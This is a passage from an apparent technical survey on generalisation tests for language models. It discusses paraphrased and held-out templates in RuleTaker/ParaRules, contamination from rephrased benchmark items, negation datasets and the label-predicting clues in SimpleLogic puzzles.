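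People can check the meaning themselves if they read the templates before the program fills the slots, since fifty templates take far less time to read than fifty thousand sentences. For *Beyond Patching* (2026), the language model Claude proposed paraphrase templates, and the researchers read each one and edited or rejected those that were clumsy or changed the meaning. Scripts then checked that every generated pair met fixed conditions, such as that the template's own words didn't give away the answer. A template that works with one filler can still fail with another. "Alan looks rather [colour]" describes his colour if the filler is "purple", but with "green" it suggests that he feels sick.

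### ParaRules

Paraphrases can go into the training set, the test set or both. If they are only in the test set, the score measures how well a model trained on the original wording handles other wordings. If the training and test sets contain different paraphrases, the score shows whether training on varied wording helps with new wordings. Clark and colleagues ran both tests with ParaRules, a paraphrased counterpart of the RuleTaker data.

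The researchers generated 10,000 new sets of facts and rules about people, without negation, and asked crowd workers to reword them creatively. Workers reworded each rule separately but all the facts about one person together. A program rejected any version that left out an attribute or added another. The researchers then turned each group of facts into a template by replacing the person's name with a slot.

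They assembled about 2,000 new contexts at random from these pieces. Because they still had the logical form of every piece, a program could work out the answers as before. It kept only contexts with a proof of at least three steps and produced 40,000 questions from them. In one context, Alan is kind, and the rules are "A kind person will certainly be young" and "Young, kind people have a habit of being nice", so Alan is nice. No reworded template appeared in more than one of the training, development and test sets.

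The program that checked the workers' rewordings looked for the attributes but did not check the sense in which they were used. For example, the paper gives "Alan is on the young side, but rough. He often feels rather blue" as a rewording of "Alan is blue. Alan is rough. Alan is young." All three attributes are present, but "blue" now means sad. The label doesn't change, because the generator computes it from is(Alan, blue). If a rule made all blue people kind, the generator would count "Alan is kind" as true, but a careful reader who took the rule to be about colour would not. A model that merely matched the word "blue" would get the item right. In another published example, a man with green teeth and blue eyes counts as both green and blue.

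The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the ParaRules test for three versions of RoBERTa.

| Depth of the question | Synthetic wording, up to depth 3 | Synthetic wording, up to depth 5 | Synthetic wording up to depth 3, plus ParaRules |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.1 | 66.6 | 98.8 |
| 0 | 84.5 | 85.8 | 99.8 |
| 1 | 75.7 | 73.6 | 99.3 |
| 2 | 49.3 | 48.6 | 98.2 |
| 3 | 21.7 | 26.6 | 96.7 |
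| 4 | 18.3 | 25.4 | 90.1 |

On reworded sentences, the best model trained only on synthetic wording scored 66.6% overall and 25.4% at depth 4. The same model had scored 99.2% at depth 4 on synthetic sentences, so proof length alone does not explain the low score. Errors in understanding individual sentences may have compounded. A four-step proof needs at least five sentences, one fact and four rules. A model that understood each reworded sentence 80% of the time would complete only about a third of such proofs (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). It would then call most of the remaining true statements false, as the depth-0 model did on synthetic sentences, which would explain a score so far below 50%.

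Adding paraphrases to the training data raised the score to 98.8%. This is almost 33 points higher than the score in the first column, which is the fairest comparison because that model had the same synthetic training data. The model trained with paraphrases can't have achieved this by recalling whole sentences, because the test templates were new to it. It had learned something about reworded facts and rules that carried over to other rewordings.

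The test rewordings came from the same collection process as the training ones, so workers had the same task and their versions had to pass the same check. Clark and colleagues split the data by template rather than by worker, so one person's favourite phrases could appear in both training and test. Different workers' versions of the same rule probably ended up in both too, because 14 attributes allow only 14 × 13 = 182 rules with a single condition. All the published examples also keep the attribute words, so a model could learn to pick them out and ignore much of the rest. The 98.8% is therefore close to an in-distribution result for this kind of rewording. It doesn't measure how the model would do with rewordings from people who had different instructions, or with ones that replaced "blue" with "the colour of the sky".

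*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* gives a reason to take this limit seriously. Fine-tuning models on reworded versions of some items from a benchmark (a standard test set) also raised their scores on the benchmark's other items, which they had not seen, but generally not on other benchmarks in the same field. The models had evidently learned something specific to that benchmark's items.

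Varied wording in training helps. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), models first memorised 100 facts for each type of relation, then trained on some of them with either one or ten wordings of the prompt. Accuracy on unseen prompts was higher with ten wordings, reaching 95%. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compared repeating one sentence with training on restatements, questions and implications of the same fact. After repetition, models scored 26 to 28 points lower under strict marking than under lenient marking, because their answers were often only approximately correct. After varied training, the difference was 3 to 4 points, though the questions and implications may have contributed as much as the restatements.

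### Leaving out one template at a time

Researchers who write their own templates can hold out each one in turn. With the five cup templates, they would train a model on the 256 sentences from four of them, test it on the 64 from the fifth, and repeat this until they had held out every template. Every object–colour pair appears in training each time, so only the sentence pattern is new in the test. The choice of templates still matters, because holding out "The cup is coloured red" tests very little if "The cup is red" stays in training.

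*Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) used this method with a network that explains verification certificates in English. A certificate is a machine-checkable record of why a system, in this case a financial compliance process, does or doesn't have a certain property. The researchers wrote four explanation templates for each of 12 categories of certificate. To grade an explanation, they had a second network reconstruct the certificate from it, and counted the explanation as sound if the reconstruction contained no wrong facts.

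When the training data included all four templates, 90.0% of the explanations of 420 new certificates were sound. When the researchers trained on three templates and tested on the fourth, the average over the four rounds was 82.4%. The loss ranged from 3 to 11 points depending on the kind of certificate. It was largest for two kinds that contain several lists of states, where the wording has to make clear which state belongs to which list.

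Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the network learned more than its templates, and its score of 82.4% on held-out templates supports that. The 7.6-point drop from the 90.0% scored with all four templates is harder to interpret, because training on only three also gives the network less variety to learn from, which could lower its score even on familiar patterns. Testing the three-template networks on their own templates as well would separate this effect from the effect of meeting an unfamiliar template. The 90.0% also depended on using an automatic checker to help choose among up to 37 versions of an explanation, and the best single setting scored only 61.7%.

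### New wordings of the instruction

Nguyen held out wordings of the instruction rather than of the input sentence. The main model, a small pretrained model called Qwen3.5-0.8B, was fine-tuned on about 7,000 examples to paraphrase Vietnamese sentences with either a small or a large change, and to do some related tasks. A paraphrase succeeded if it had the requested amount of change and kept the meaning. Nguyen then ran every test input again with an instruction whose wording had not appeared in training.

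Nguyen reports that this lowered the fine-tuned models' scores by between 0 and 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the paper's table shows one comparison model falling by 0.08, from 0.76 to 0.68. The main model's success rate fell most on small changes, from 0.73 to 0.67. Nguyen takes the results to mean that the models respond to the meaning of an instruction and not to a memorised template.

That is plausible, but the model's earlier training explains much of the result. Qwen had been trained on many kinds of instruction before Nguyen fine-tuned it, whereas the certificate network had fewer than a million parameters and learned all its English from the 48 templates. It is not surprising that the certificate network had more difficulty with an unfamiliar pattern.

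The Qwen model also scored differently on the two wordings before fine-tuning. Its success with large changes rose from 0.08 to 0.17 with the new wording, while its accuracy in judging whether two sentences meant the same fell from 0.75 to 0.66. Memorisation during fine-tuning can't explain these differences, so one wording must have suited the model better on each task. A loss of 0.06 after fine-tuning is smaller than either difference. Researchers should therefore test a model on both wordings before fine-tuning as well as after.

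Comparing two training methods avoids some of this difficulty but answers a narrower question. In *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, one method led the other by 0.1056 on the original questions and by 0.1058 on the reworded ones, so the lead didn't depend on the wording. Both methods could still have lost about the same amount of accuracy on the reworded questions.

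### Training on paraphrases and testing on the original

Researchers can also reverse the design, training on the paraphrases and testing on the original wording. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) did this in *HUBBLE* with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They inserted reworded exam questions with their answers into the training text of two models, one with 1 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) and one with 8 billion. Some questions appeared once and others up to 256 times, with a new rewording each time. Both models still scored at chance (25% with four options) on the original questions.

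This appears to contradict the ParaRules result, but the models were trained differently. Wei and colleagues inserted their text during pretraining, not fine-tuning, and in the main version of the experiment all the inserted material made up only 0.08% of the 100 billion training tokens. The models were also poor at the exam to begin with. An 8-billion-parameter model with the same amount of ordinary training scored 28.0%, so it could hardly answer such questions in any wording. For ParaRules, Clark and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on synthetic and reworded items together, so it could learn the reasoning task from the plain synthetic sentences while it learned to read the reworded ones.

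An earlier fine-tuning experiment with the same exam had the opposite outcome. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on reworded MMLU test questions for 16 epochs. Its score on the original questions rose from 54.8% to 85.9%, or to 89.9% when they reworded the questions but left the answer options unchanged. Training on Chinese translations of both the questions and the answer options raised it to 80.9%. Wei and colleagues followed the same rewording instructions, so the style of the paraphrases is unlikely to explain the difference. Llama 2 could already answer over half of the questions, and its fine-tuning data was the reworded exam alone, not mixed into web text.

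In the Hubble experiment, the outcome depended on what the models had to retrieve. Wei and colleagues also inserted paraphrased biographies of invented people into the training data. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on these picked out a missing fact 89% of the time when given everything else about the person, compared with 100% for a model trained on exact copies. It did better than that model when given only the name. The researchers had required every paraphrase to include all of the person's details, so the model saw the name and the answer together in many different sentences. The correct answer in the exam, by contrast, is a letter, which means nothing without the list of options.

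The size of the training batch (the amount of text a model processes before each adjustment of its weights) may matter too. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining several models on scientific papers, court opinions and medical cases that were new to them. Repeating the original text helped for about 20 exposures, after which a 7-billion-parameter model began to overfit. Mixing in nine paraphrases kept it improving until about 40 exposures. Only models with at least 7 billion parameters benefited from the paraphrases. The benefit shrank as batches grew, probably because larger batches contain more unrelated text, which also prevents overfitting. With 1,024 sequences per batch, the size used for Hubble, paraphrases did not consistently work better than repeating the original.

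Lee and colleagues use this to reconcile two earlier studies, in which paraphrases helped with batches of 96 but hurt with batches of 2,048. Nguyen's study and that of Rodriguez and colleagues both used batches of 16. Fine-tuning on a small template dataset is usually closer to those conditions than to Hubble's, so a chance-level score after pretraining on paraphrases is weak evidence that paraphrases would fail in such fine-tuning.

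## Negation and the word "not" as a clue

Unlike a paraphrase, which changes the words of a sentence but keeps the answer, negation flips the answer by adding one word. After "The cup is not red", the answer to "Is the cup red?" is "no", but a model that only searches the statement for "red" still answers "yes". A model that copies the answer from the most similar training item also fails if that item is "The cup is red. Is the cup red?" Negated sentences can therefore expose shortcuts that affirmative ones leave hidden. They can also introduce a new shortcut if the dataset is generated in a way that lets a model answer from the word "not" alone.

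### Four kinds of negation

Negating a statement looks like a matter of inserting "not", and for "The cup is red" it is. "The cup is red and the box is blue" is harder. It is false if either half is false, so its negation is "The cup is not red or the box is not blue." So, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Thunder-NUBench*, give rules for working through such sentences piece by piece:

- neg(*P* and *Q*) = neg(*P*) or neg(*Q*)
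- neg(*P* or *Q*) = neg(*P*) and neg(*Q*)
- neg(if *P*, *Q*) = *P* and neg(*Q*)

In classical logic, the negation of "If the cup is red, the box is blue" is "The cup is red and the box is not blue." People often accept "If the cup is red, the box is not blue" instead, so a generator that follows logic will sometimes produce negations that look wrong to readers. A generator that puts "not" into only one part of a longer sentence produces what So and colleagues call local negation, which doesn't negate the whole sentence.

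Negating a question is riskier, because "Isn't the cup red?" usually asks for confirmation, and a "yes" means the cup is red. *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies* (Kim, Koo and Lim, 2025) avoids this in its yes/no questions by negating the answer rather than the verb, as in "Is {not Beijing} the capital of China?", where "{not Beijing}" stands for anything other than Beijing. This removes the ambiguity, but the wording hardly resembles English. RuleTaker avoids the problem by having the model judge a statement, such as "Dave is not blue", as true or false.

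Replacing a word with its opposite negates a sentence only for some pairs. So et al. accept complementary pairs such as "occupied" and "vacant", where one or the other must hold. They reject "hot" and "cold", because soup that isn't hot may be lukewarm, and "buy" and "sell", which describe two sides of one event. Colours have no opposites. If each object has one colour, "The cup is blue" implies "The cup is not red", but not the reverse. A test that swaps in opposites may therefore measure something different from a test that inserts "not".

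RuleTaker's closed-world assumption (unproven means false) is also a kind of negation, but it needs no negative word in the text.

### How RuleTaker balances "not"

In the RuleTaker example described earlier, Bob and Charlie are big, and big people are rough. Clark and colleagues drew four types of question from each context:

| What the generator does | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a fact it can prove | Bob is rough. | true |
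| Adds "not" to a fact it can prove | Charlie is not rough. | false |
| Takes a fact it can't prove | Bob is kind. | false |
| Adds "not" to a fact it can't prove | Dave is not blue. | true |

The generator adds "not" to half of the unproven facts it selects, which turns them into true questions. Clark and colleagues did this for variety, but it also prevents a shortcut. Without this step, three quarters of the answers would be "false", including the answer to every question containing "not". When the context contains no negation, the step makes "not" equally common in true and false questions, so the word alone doesn't predict the answer.

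Half of the contexts contain negation, and in these the closed-world assumption also affects the rules. In the bird puzzle, one rule says that a bird can fly if it is not abnormal. Arthur is a bird, and nothing shows that he is abnormal, so the program concludes that he can fly. If the text also said that Arthur was an ostrich, another rule would make him abnormal, and the program would no longer reach that conclusion. Adding a sentence can therefore make a true statement false, and removing one can do the reverse, so Clark and colleagues ran their sentence-deletion experiment only on contexts without negation.

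Under this assumption, the program would treat Arthur as unwounded even without the fact "Arthur is not wounded", so adding it should change none of the answers. A model could ignore every negative fact without lowering its score, so a high score is evidence that it handles "not" in rules and questions, but not in facts. The form of the negation mattered little, since accuracy was about the same whether the bird puzzle used "can fly" and "cannot fly" or "is flying" and "is not flying".

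### Six questions about a cup

Suppose a researcher adds negation to the cup data by making half of the statements negative, and the question always repeats the stated colour without "not". The generator then produces only two kinds of item:

- The cup is red. Is the cup red? (yes)
- The cup is not red. Is the cup red? (no)

The word search fails on half of these examples, but a model can answer all of them by checking whether the statement contains "not", without using the colour or the question. The partial-input baseline, the accuracy reachable from only part of the input, is therefore 100%.

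An obvious repair is to vary independently whether the statement contains "not", whether the question contains "not", and whether the two name the same colour. This gives eight combinations. Two have no definite answer, because a cup that isn't red might or might not be blue. The other six give three "yes" answers and three "no" answers. The last two columns of the table show the answers that two shortcuts give.

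| Statement | Question | Correct answer | "Yes" if the question contains "not" | "Yes" if statement and question match exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cup is red. | Is the cup red? | yes | no (wrong) | yes |
| The cup is red. | Is the cup blue? | no | no | no |
| The cup is red. | Is the cup not red? | no | yes (wrong) | no |
| The cup is red. | Is the cup not blue? | yes | yes | no (wrong) |
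| The cup is not red. | Is the cup red? | no | no | no |
| The cup is not red. | Is the cup not red? | yes | yes | yes |
| Score with all six equally common | | | 4/6 | 5/6 |

An exact match here means that the colour is the same and "not" appears in both sentences or in neither. Although the answers are balanced, looking for "not" in the question scores 67%, and exact matching scores 83%.

The researcher might notice the first of these figures and duplicate the two cases where looking for "not" fails, those with an affirmative statement and the same colour in the question. This gives eight items, still with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. Looking for "not" in the question now scores 4/8, no better than guessing, but exact matching becomes more accurate, scoring 7/8.

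No other choice of frequencies solves this. Exact matching fails only on "The cup is red. Is the cup not blue?", so that case would have to make up half the data to bring exact matching down to 50%. The two cases where looking for "not" fails would then have to make up the other half. To keep the answers balanced, that half could contain only "The cup is red. Is the cup not red?", whose answer is "no". But then a model could score 100% by answering "yes" whenever the colours differ.

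The researcher can instead report a separate score for each case. A model that relies on exact matching will get everything right except "Is the cup not blue?", where it will score zero. An average of 83% or 87.5% would hide this failure.

The closed-world assumption would provide answers for the two missing combinations, but it wouldn't remove the shortcuts. After "The cup is not red", the answer to "Is the cup blue?" would be "no", and the answer to "Is the cup not blue?" would be "yes". Answering "yes" when the question contains "not" and "no" otherwise would then be right in six cases out of eight, or 75%, more than before.

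### "Not" in sentences that people wrote

Datasets written by people can have this problem too. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found it in the best-known inference datasets of the time. Crowd workers had read a sentence, the premise, and written three hypotheses that had to be definitely true, possibly true and definitely false given the premise. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, the false hypothesis was that she "is not taking money for any of her sticks".

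Adding a negative word is a quick way to contradict something, and many workers evidently did so. Words such as "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" became strong signs of a contradiction. A simple classifier that saw only the hypothesis correctly labelled 67% of the test items in SNLI and about 53% in its successor, MultiNLI. Always choosing the most common of the three labels would have scored about 35%. Vague words and sentence length were also clues, and even the most telling words were not very frequent.

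Full models benefited from such clues too. The best of three scored 93.4% on the SNLI items that the hypothesis-only classifier got right, but 72.7% on the rest. These models are now obsolete, but the problem was in the data. Gururangan and colleagues warned that deleting all contradictions containing "no" would leave the word mostly in the other two classes, making it a clue to a different answer.

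The link between negation and contradiction depends on who writes the sentences. *IndoNLI* (2021), an Indonesian dataset of the same type, has one part written by lay people and another by experts. The three words most strongly associated with contradiction were all negative in the lay part, compared with only one of the top three in the expert part.

To find telling words, Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a word and an answer occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

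PMI(word, answer) = log [ *p*(word, answer) / (*p*(word) × *p*(answer)) ].

A value of zero means the word gives no information about the answer. In the six cup cases, the value for "not" in the question and the answer "yes" is log(4/3), or about 0.29. After the doubling, it is exactly zero, as is the value for "not" in the statement. Checking single words would therefore reveal no problem in the dataset where exact matching scores 87.5%, because that shortcut depends on comparing the statement with the question.

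### Learning where "not" belongs

Fine-tuning can teach a model to look for "not" without teaching it what "not" applies to. Thunder-NUBench distinguishes these two skills better than most datasets. Each of its 1,261 test items gives a sentence, usually a long one from Wikipedia, and four options, one of which is the correct negation. One sentence says that chromosome 2 is the second-largest human chromosome and spans more than 242 million base pairs. The correct option denies that it is the second-largest. The local negation denies only the number of base pairs, the contradiction calls it the smallest chromosome, and the paraphrase restates the original.

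So and colleagues wrote the negations by hand because language models often put "not" in the wrong part of the sentence. The earlier *This is not a Dataset* (2023) instead used templates, generating true and false sentences from patterns and a database of word relations. The models in that study judged affirmative sentences well both before and after fine-tuning, but this doesn't show that they could judge negated ones.

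So and colleagues fine-tuned 20 models, all with fewer than 10 billion parameters, on 3,772 separate pairs, each a sentence and its negation. They then tested the models in two formats. One compared how probable each option was as a continuation of the prompt, and the other required the model to choose a letter from A to D. With the shorter of two instructions, average accuracy rose from 46% to 74% in the continuation format but only from 48% to 57% in the letter format. The training pairs had taught the models to write negations, not to choose letters, so much of what they learned didn't carry over to the letter format. A few models did slightly worse with letters after fine-tuning.

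The errors of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct show more clearly what changed. The table gives the percentage of all items on which the model preferred each option in the continuation format.

| Option | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct negation | 46.4 | 77.1 |
| Local negation | 39.6 | 19.8 |
| Contradiction | 12.8 | 2.9 |
| Paraphrase | 1.2 | 0.2 |

Contradictions and paraphrases normally contain no added "not", so a model could avoid nearly all of them by preferring options with that word. It would then have to guess between the correct negation and the local one. Before fine-tuning, when Llama chose one of those two, it was right 54% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Afterwards it was right 80% of the time, so it had learned something about where "not" belongs. It might still have learned a simpler rule than the intended one, such as choosing the option with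 the earliest "not", since the main clause often comes first. Llama still chose the local negation for a third of the sentences with an adverbial clause, as in "because it was not raining".

The task isn't easy for people either. Eleven native or highly proficient English speakers averaged 78% on a sample of 50 items, with scores from 58% to 96%. Larger models did better without any fine-tuning. With the more detailed instruction, GPT-4.1 scored 93.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 91.5%. Newer models have since replaced both.

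### The same answer to opposite questions

A model may answer a negated question wrongly because it doesn't know the subject. Kim and colleagues therefore gave the model a passage containing the answer and asked each question with and without the negation. If the passage says that Jimi Hendrix set fire to his guitar at the Monterey Pop festival, "Jimi Hendrix" is right for "Who set fire to his guitar?" and wrong for "Who did not set fire to his guitar?" Their "negation blindness" score is the percentage of all questions for which a model answers the affirmative version correctly and repeats that answer for the negated one.

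They tested four models as released, without fine-tuning, in four formats:

| Model | Yes/no | Multiple choice | Fill in the blank | Free answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 30.9 | 36.0 | 49.2 | 43.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.5 | 67.7 | 49.2 | 34.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 31.7 | 67.1 | 42.7 | 27.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 49.7 | 34.0 | 53.4 | 26.1 |

Three of the four options in the multiple-choice test are correct answers to "Who did not?", so guessing would score 75%. Llama scored 31.2% and Mistral 32.9%, so both usually chose the one incorrect name.

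The score has a weakness, though. It counts all questions, including those where the model got the affirmative version wrong, so a model that gets fewer of those right has fewer chances to appear blind. Kim and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 Turbo was the least blind on yes/no questions, but it answered only 75.8% of the affirmative versions correctly, compared with 91.0% for Mistral. GPT-3.5 Turbo repeated its answer for 41% of the questions it had answered correctly and Mistral for 35%, which reverses their order.

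Only one comparison in the main experiments involved further training. A version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to reason for longer had a blindness score of 17.4% on free answers, compared with 46.9% for the original. Accuracy on affirmative questions fell slightly, from 88.8% to 86.0%.

Newer models still make this mistake. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) counted only questions that a model had first answered correctly, which avoids the weakness in the blindness score. Adding a negation left between 37% and 71% of answers unchanged across eight models, including 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. This may be partly because people rarely ask questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?"

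A wrong answer doesn't prove that a model can't process negation. According to *How Language Models Process Negation*, open-weight models contain components that handle negation correctly even when the final answer is wrong. Other components in the later layers promote simple shortcuts, and disabling those components greatly improved accuracy.

Yoon and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma 3-12B on negated questions from one of their six sources. With standard fine-tuning, the share of answers that changed under negation rose from 58% to 97% on new questions from the same source, and from 47% to 87% on the other five. These results count as good out-of-distribution generalisation by the usual standard, but the model had come to rely on a few stock replies. On the source used for training, the share of answers taken up by the most common reply to each kind of question rose from about 9% to 92%.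 With a training method that Yoon and colleagues designed to avoid this, nearly as many answers changed under negation and most of the variety remained.

A model that gives a stock reply to negated questions will be wrong when that reply is the answer the question excludes. If it says "Paris" whenever someone asks what is not the capital of a country, it will be right about Spain but wrong about France. Standard fine-tuning raised the share of changed answers from 53% to 95% when the model's most common reply under negation differed from the original answer, but lowered it from 34% to 19% when the two were the same.

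## Clues to the answer that the generator leaves behind

If "not" predicts the answer, a researcher can change how often the generator pairs the word with each answer. But in puzzles made of facts and rules, some clues follow from the logic itself, so nearly any random generator produces them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) found this in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, using SimpleLogic, a set of puzzles simple enough to rule out most other causes of model failure.

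### SimpleLogic

Each SimpleLogic puzzle is about one person, Alice. It lists some facts ("Alice is brave") and some rules ("If brave and calm, then fair") and asks whether Alice has a certain attribute. The answer is "true" if the facts and rules prove it and "false" otherwise, as in RuleTaker, but SimpleLogic never uses "not". All facts share one template and all rules another. The templates are filled with 150 adjectives, such as "happy" and "complicated", whose meanings never affect the answer. A puzzle uses between 5 and 30 of them, with at most four rules per adjective and one to three conditions per rule. The deepest proofs have six steps.

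Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a Transformer from 2018, to answer these puzzles. They first ruled out the possibility that BERT was too small for the task. BERT processes text through 12 successive layers. The researchers worked out by hand a set of internal numbers that makes the first layer read in the facts and rules and each later layer carry out one step of reasoning. In each step, the layer checks every rule against the adjectives found to be true so far, and marks the rule's conclusion as true if all its conditions are. The last layer also reads off the answer. A network with *n* layers can therefore solve any puzzle that needs at most *n* − 2 steps, which is 10 for BERT. The network they built this way made no mistakes. The construction proves that a solution exists, though training may not find it.

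### Two ways to draw the same puzzles

Drawing from all possible SimpleLogic puzzles with equal probability would be useless, because over 99.99% of them have the maximum of 30 adjectives and 120 rules. The researchers instead wrote two generators that can each produce every puzzle, but the two differ in how often they produce each one.

The first, Rule-Priority, draws facts and rules at random and then works out the answers. Suppose it draws the facts that Alice is brave and calm, and these rules:

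- If angry and brave, then dull.
- If brave, then eager.
- If brave and calm, then fair.

Alice is therefore also eager and fair. "Angry" and "dull" count as false. The generator then picks one of the six adjectives for the question.

The second, Label-Priority, chooses the answers first. It might make "brave", "calm", "eager" and "fair" true and "angry" and "dull" false, and then look for facts and rules that agree. It may add "If angry and brave, then dull", because "angry" is false, but not "If brave, then dull". It can produce the same puzzle as the first generator, but it sorts the adjectives into layers and builds rules from each layer to the next, linking true adjectives to true ones and false to false, so some kinds of puzzle turn up more often than under Rule-Priority.

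The researchers made 560,000 puzzles with each generator, 80,000 for each depth from 0 to 6, and kept some of each for testing. The table gives the percentage of correct answers by depth.

| Trained on | Tested on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
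| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 95.6 |
| Both | Altered Label-Priority | 98.1 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

A model trained on Rule-Priority puzzles scored 95.5% at depth 6 on puzzles from the same distribution, but only 57.3% on Label-Priority puzzles of the same depth. Training on both kinds seemed to solve the problem, but accuracy at depth 6 fell to 55.2% after a slight change to the Label-Priority generator that tended to give conclusions more alternative proofs. The vocabulary, templates and correct rule stayed the same throughout.

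### Why the number of rules predicts the answer

Adding a rule to a SimpleLogic puzzle can make a new conclusion provable, but it can never undo a proof. A puzzle with more rules is therefore more likely to have the answer "true". In the Rule-Priority data, 49.9% of puzzles with 38 rules had that answer, compared with 92.7% of those with 80 rules. A model can do well on puzzles with many rules by answering "true" without applying any of them.

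The number of facts is a clue for the same reason. So is the average number of adjectives per rule, since a rule with three conditions is less likely to apply than a rule with one. These clues exist under both generators and under uniform sampling, but their strength varies, so a model that has learned how much to rely on them in one dataset will rely on them too much or too little in another.

To remove a clue, the researcher can balance the labels so that the feature no longer predicts them. If label 1 stands for "true", the condition is

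P(label = 1 | feature = *x*) = 0.5 for every value *x*.

The simplest way is to discard surplus "true" puzzles, but little may remain. Of the 2,322 puzzles with 80 rules, only about 170 had the answer "false", so balancing them would leave 339 in all. Puzzles with 38 rules would then be 20 times as common as puzzles with 80. To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues also kept the size of the dataset and the frequency of each rule count unchanged, which meant generating many more puzzles than they needed. If a share *p* of the puzzles with some feature are "true", the generator has to make

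*k* = 1 / (2(1 − *p*))

times as many of them to find enough "false" ones. The factor grows quickly as *p* approaches 1. Balancing puzzles with up to 80 rules, about 90% of the data, required ten times the original number and 20 hours on a 40-core processor. Going up to 110 rules would have required over 100 times as many.

Partially balancing the training data raised the model's accuracy on Label-Priority puzzles at depth 6 from 57.3% to 68.1%. The original model scored 95.5% on ordinary Rule-Priority puzzles but only 88.3% on balanced ones. The researchers attribute this drop to the model's use of the rule count, because the balanced puzzles were selected from the ordinary ones.

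Balancing several features together costs far more, because in combination they predict the answer better than any one of them does.

| Puzzles with | Share with the answer "true" | Data needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 times |
| 15 facts and 2.65 to 2.75 adjectives per rule | 97.5% | 20 times |
| the same, and 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 times |

Each row covers one combination of values, and other combinations may be even more lopsided. Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody can remove all such clues from training data, because there are too many to list, let alone balance.

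That conclusion depends on generating puzzles at random and discarding most of them. A generator can also balance the true and false questions about each context, as RuleTaker's does, so that the number of rules is almost no help in predicting the answer. This removes clues in the context alone with hardly any extra work, but it leaves clues that connect the context with the question, such as how many rules end in the adjective the question asks about.

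### Had BERT learned to reason?

Zhang and colleagues say that BERT "has not learned to reason". A model that had learned the correct rule would score the same on puzzles from both generators, because the rule gives the right answer to all of them. BERT's scores differed, so it had learned something else. This argument is sound if learning to reason means learning a procedure that works for every puzzle in the set.

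The BERT model trained on Rule-Priority puzzles still scored 99.3% on Label-Priority puzzles of depth 2 and 96.0% at depth 3. Counting rules could not achieve that, so besides any clues, the model had probably learned some way of chaining short proofs that failed on longer ones. The evidence that the model trained on Label-Priority puzzles relied on clues is much stronger, since its score fell to 66.9% on Rule-Priority questions that needed just one rule.

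The rule count also explains only part of the failure. Balancing it recovered about 11 of the 38 points between 95.5% and 57.3%. The researchers believe other clues explain the rest, and they may be right, but they didn't balance those clues and retrain the model.

Their objection does apply to anyone who infers reasoning from an in-distribution score, even one as high as RuleTaker's 99%. Researchers still draw this inference. For example, *Think Deep, Speak Once* (2026) describes a network trained on 5,000 RuleTaker items and treats its 97.6% accuracy on 3,000 other items as proof that it can reason.

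### Contradictions with short and long proofs

*Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?* (Schlegel, Pavlov and Pratt-Hartmann, 2022) found a similar pattern with a different task and three newer networks (RoBERTa, XLNet and ELECTRA). The model reads 15 to 30 sentences, such as "Every artist is a beekeeper" and "Some carpenter is not a dentist", and decides whether they can all be true together. The generator fills the templates at random, and a theorem prover computes the answer. The sentences come from five small languages of increasing complexity, with different nouns and verbs for training and testing.

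Average accuracy on new random sets ranged from 74% to 94%, depending on the language. In most of the languages, it fell only slightly on sets of 30 to 40 sentences. These longer sets were hardly harder, since a contradiction involved 3.58 sentences on average, compared with 3.50 in the shorter sets, and most of the extra sentences were irrelevant to it. The small drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence of generalisation to harder problems.

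The length of the proof mattered much more. Averaged over the five languages, models trained on ordinary random sets recognised 93% of contradictions with short proofs and 68% of those with long ones. Models trained only on contradictions with longer proofs recognised 92% of those with very long proofs but only 59% of those with short ones. A reasoner that could find the long proofs should also have been able to find the short ones.

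Even the 92% overstates performance, because it covers only contradictory sets. In the simplest language, the model trained on longer proofs recognised every contradiction with a very long proof, but got only 57% of the consistent sets right because it labelled many of them contradictory.

Schlegel and colleagues also built contradictions by linking sentences into a chain, such as "every artist is a beekeeper, every beekeeper is a carpenter, but some artist is not a carpenter". To make a consistent counterpart, the generator reversed one link, which left few superficial differences between the two. RoBERTa trained on chains of two to six links scored 96% on chains of up to ten. On random sets in the same language it scored 54%, although its training data had covered every type of contradiction that can occur there. The other two networks never learned the chains. The researchers say that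 such tests have "only negative predictive power", because a low score shows that an ability is missing but a high score doesn't establish that it is present.

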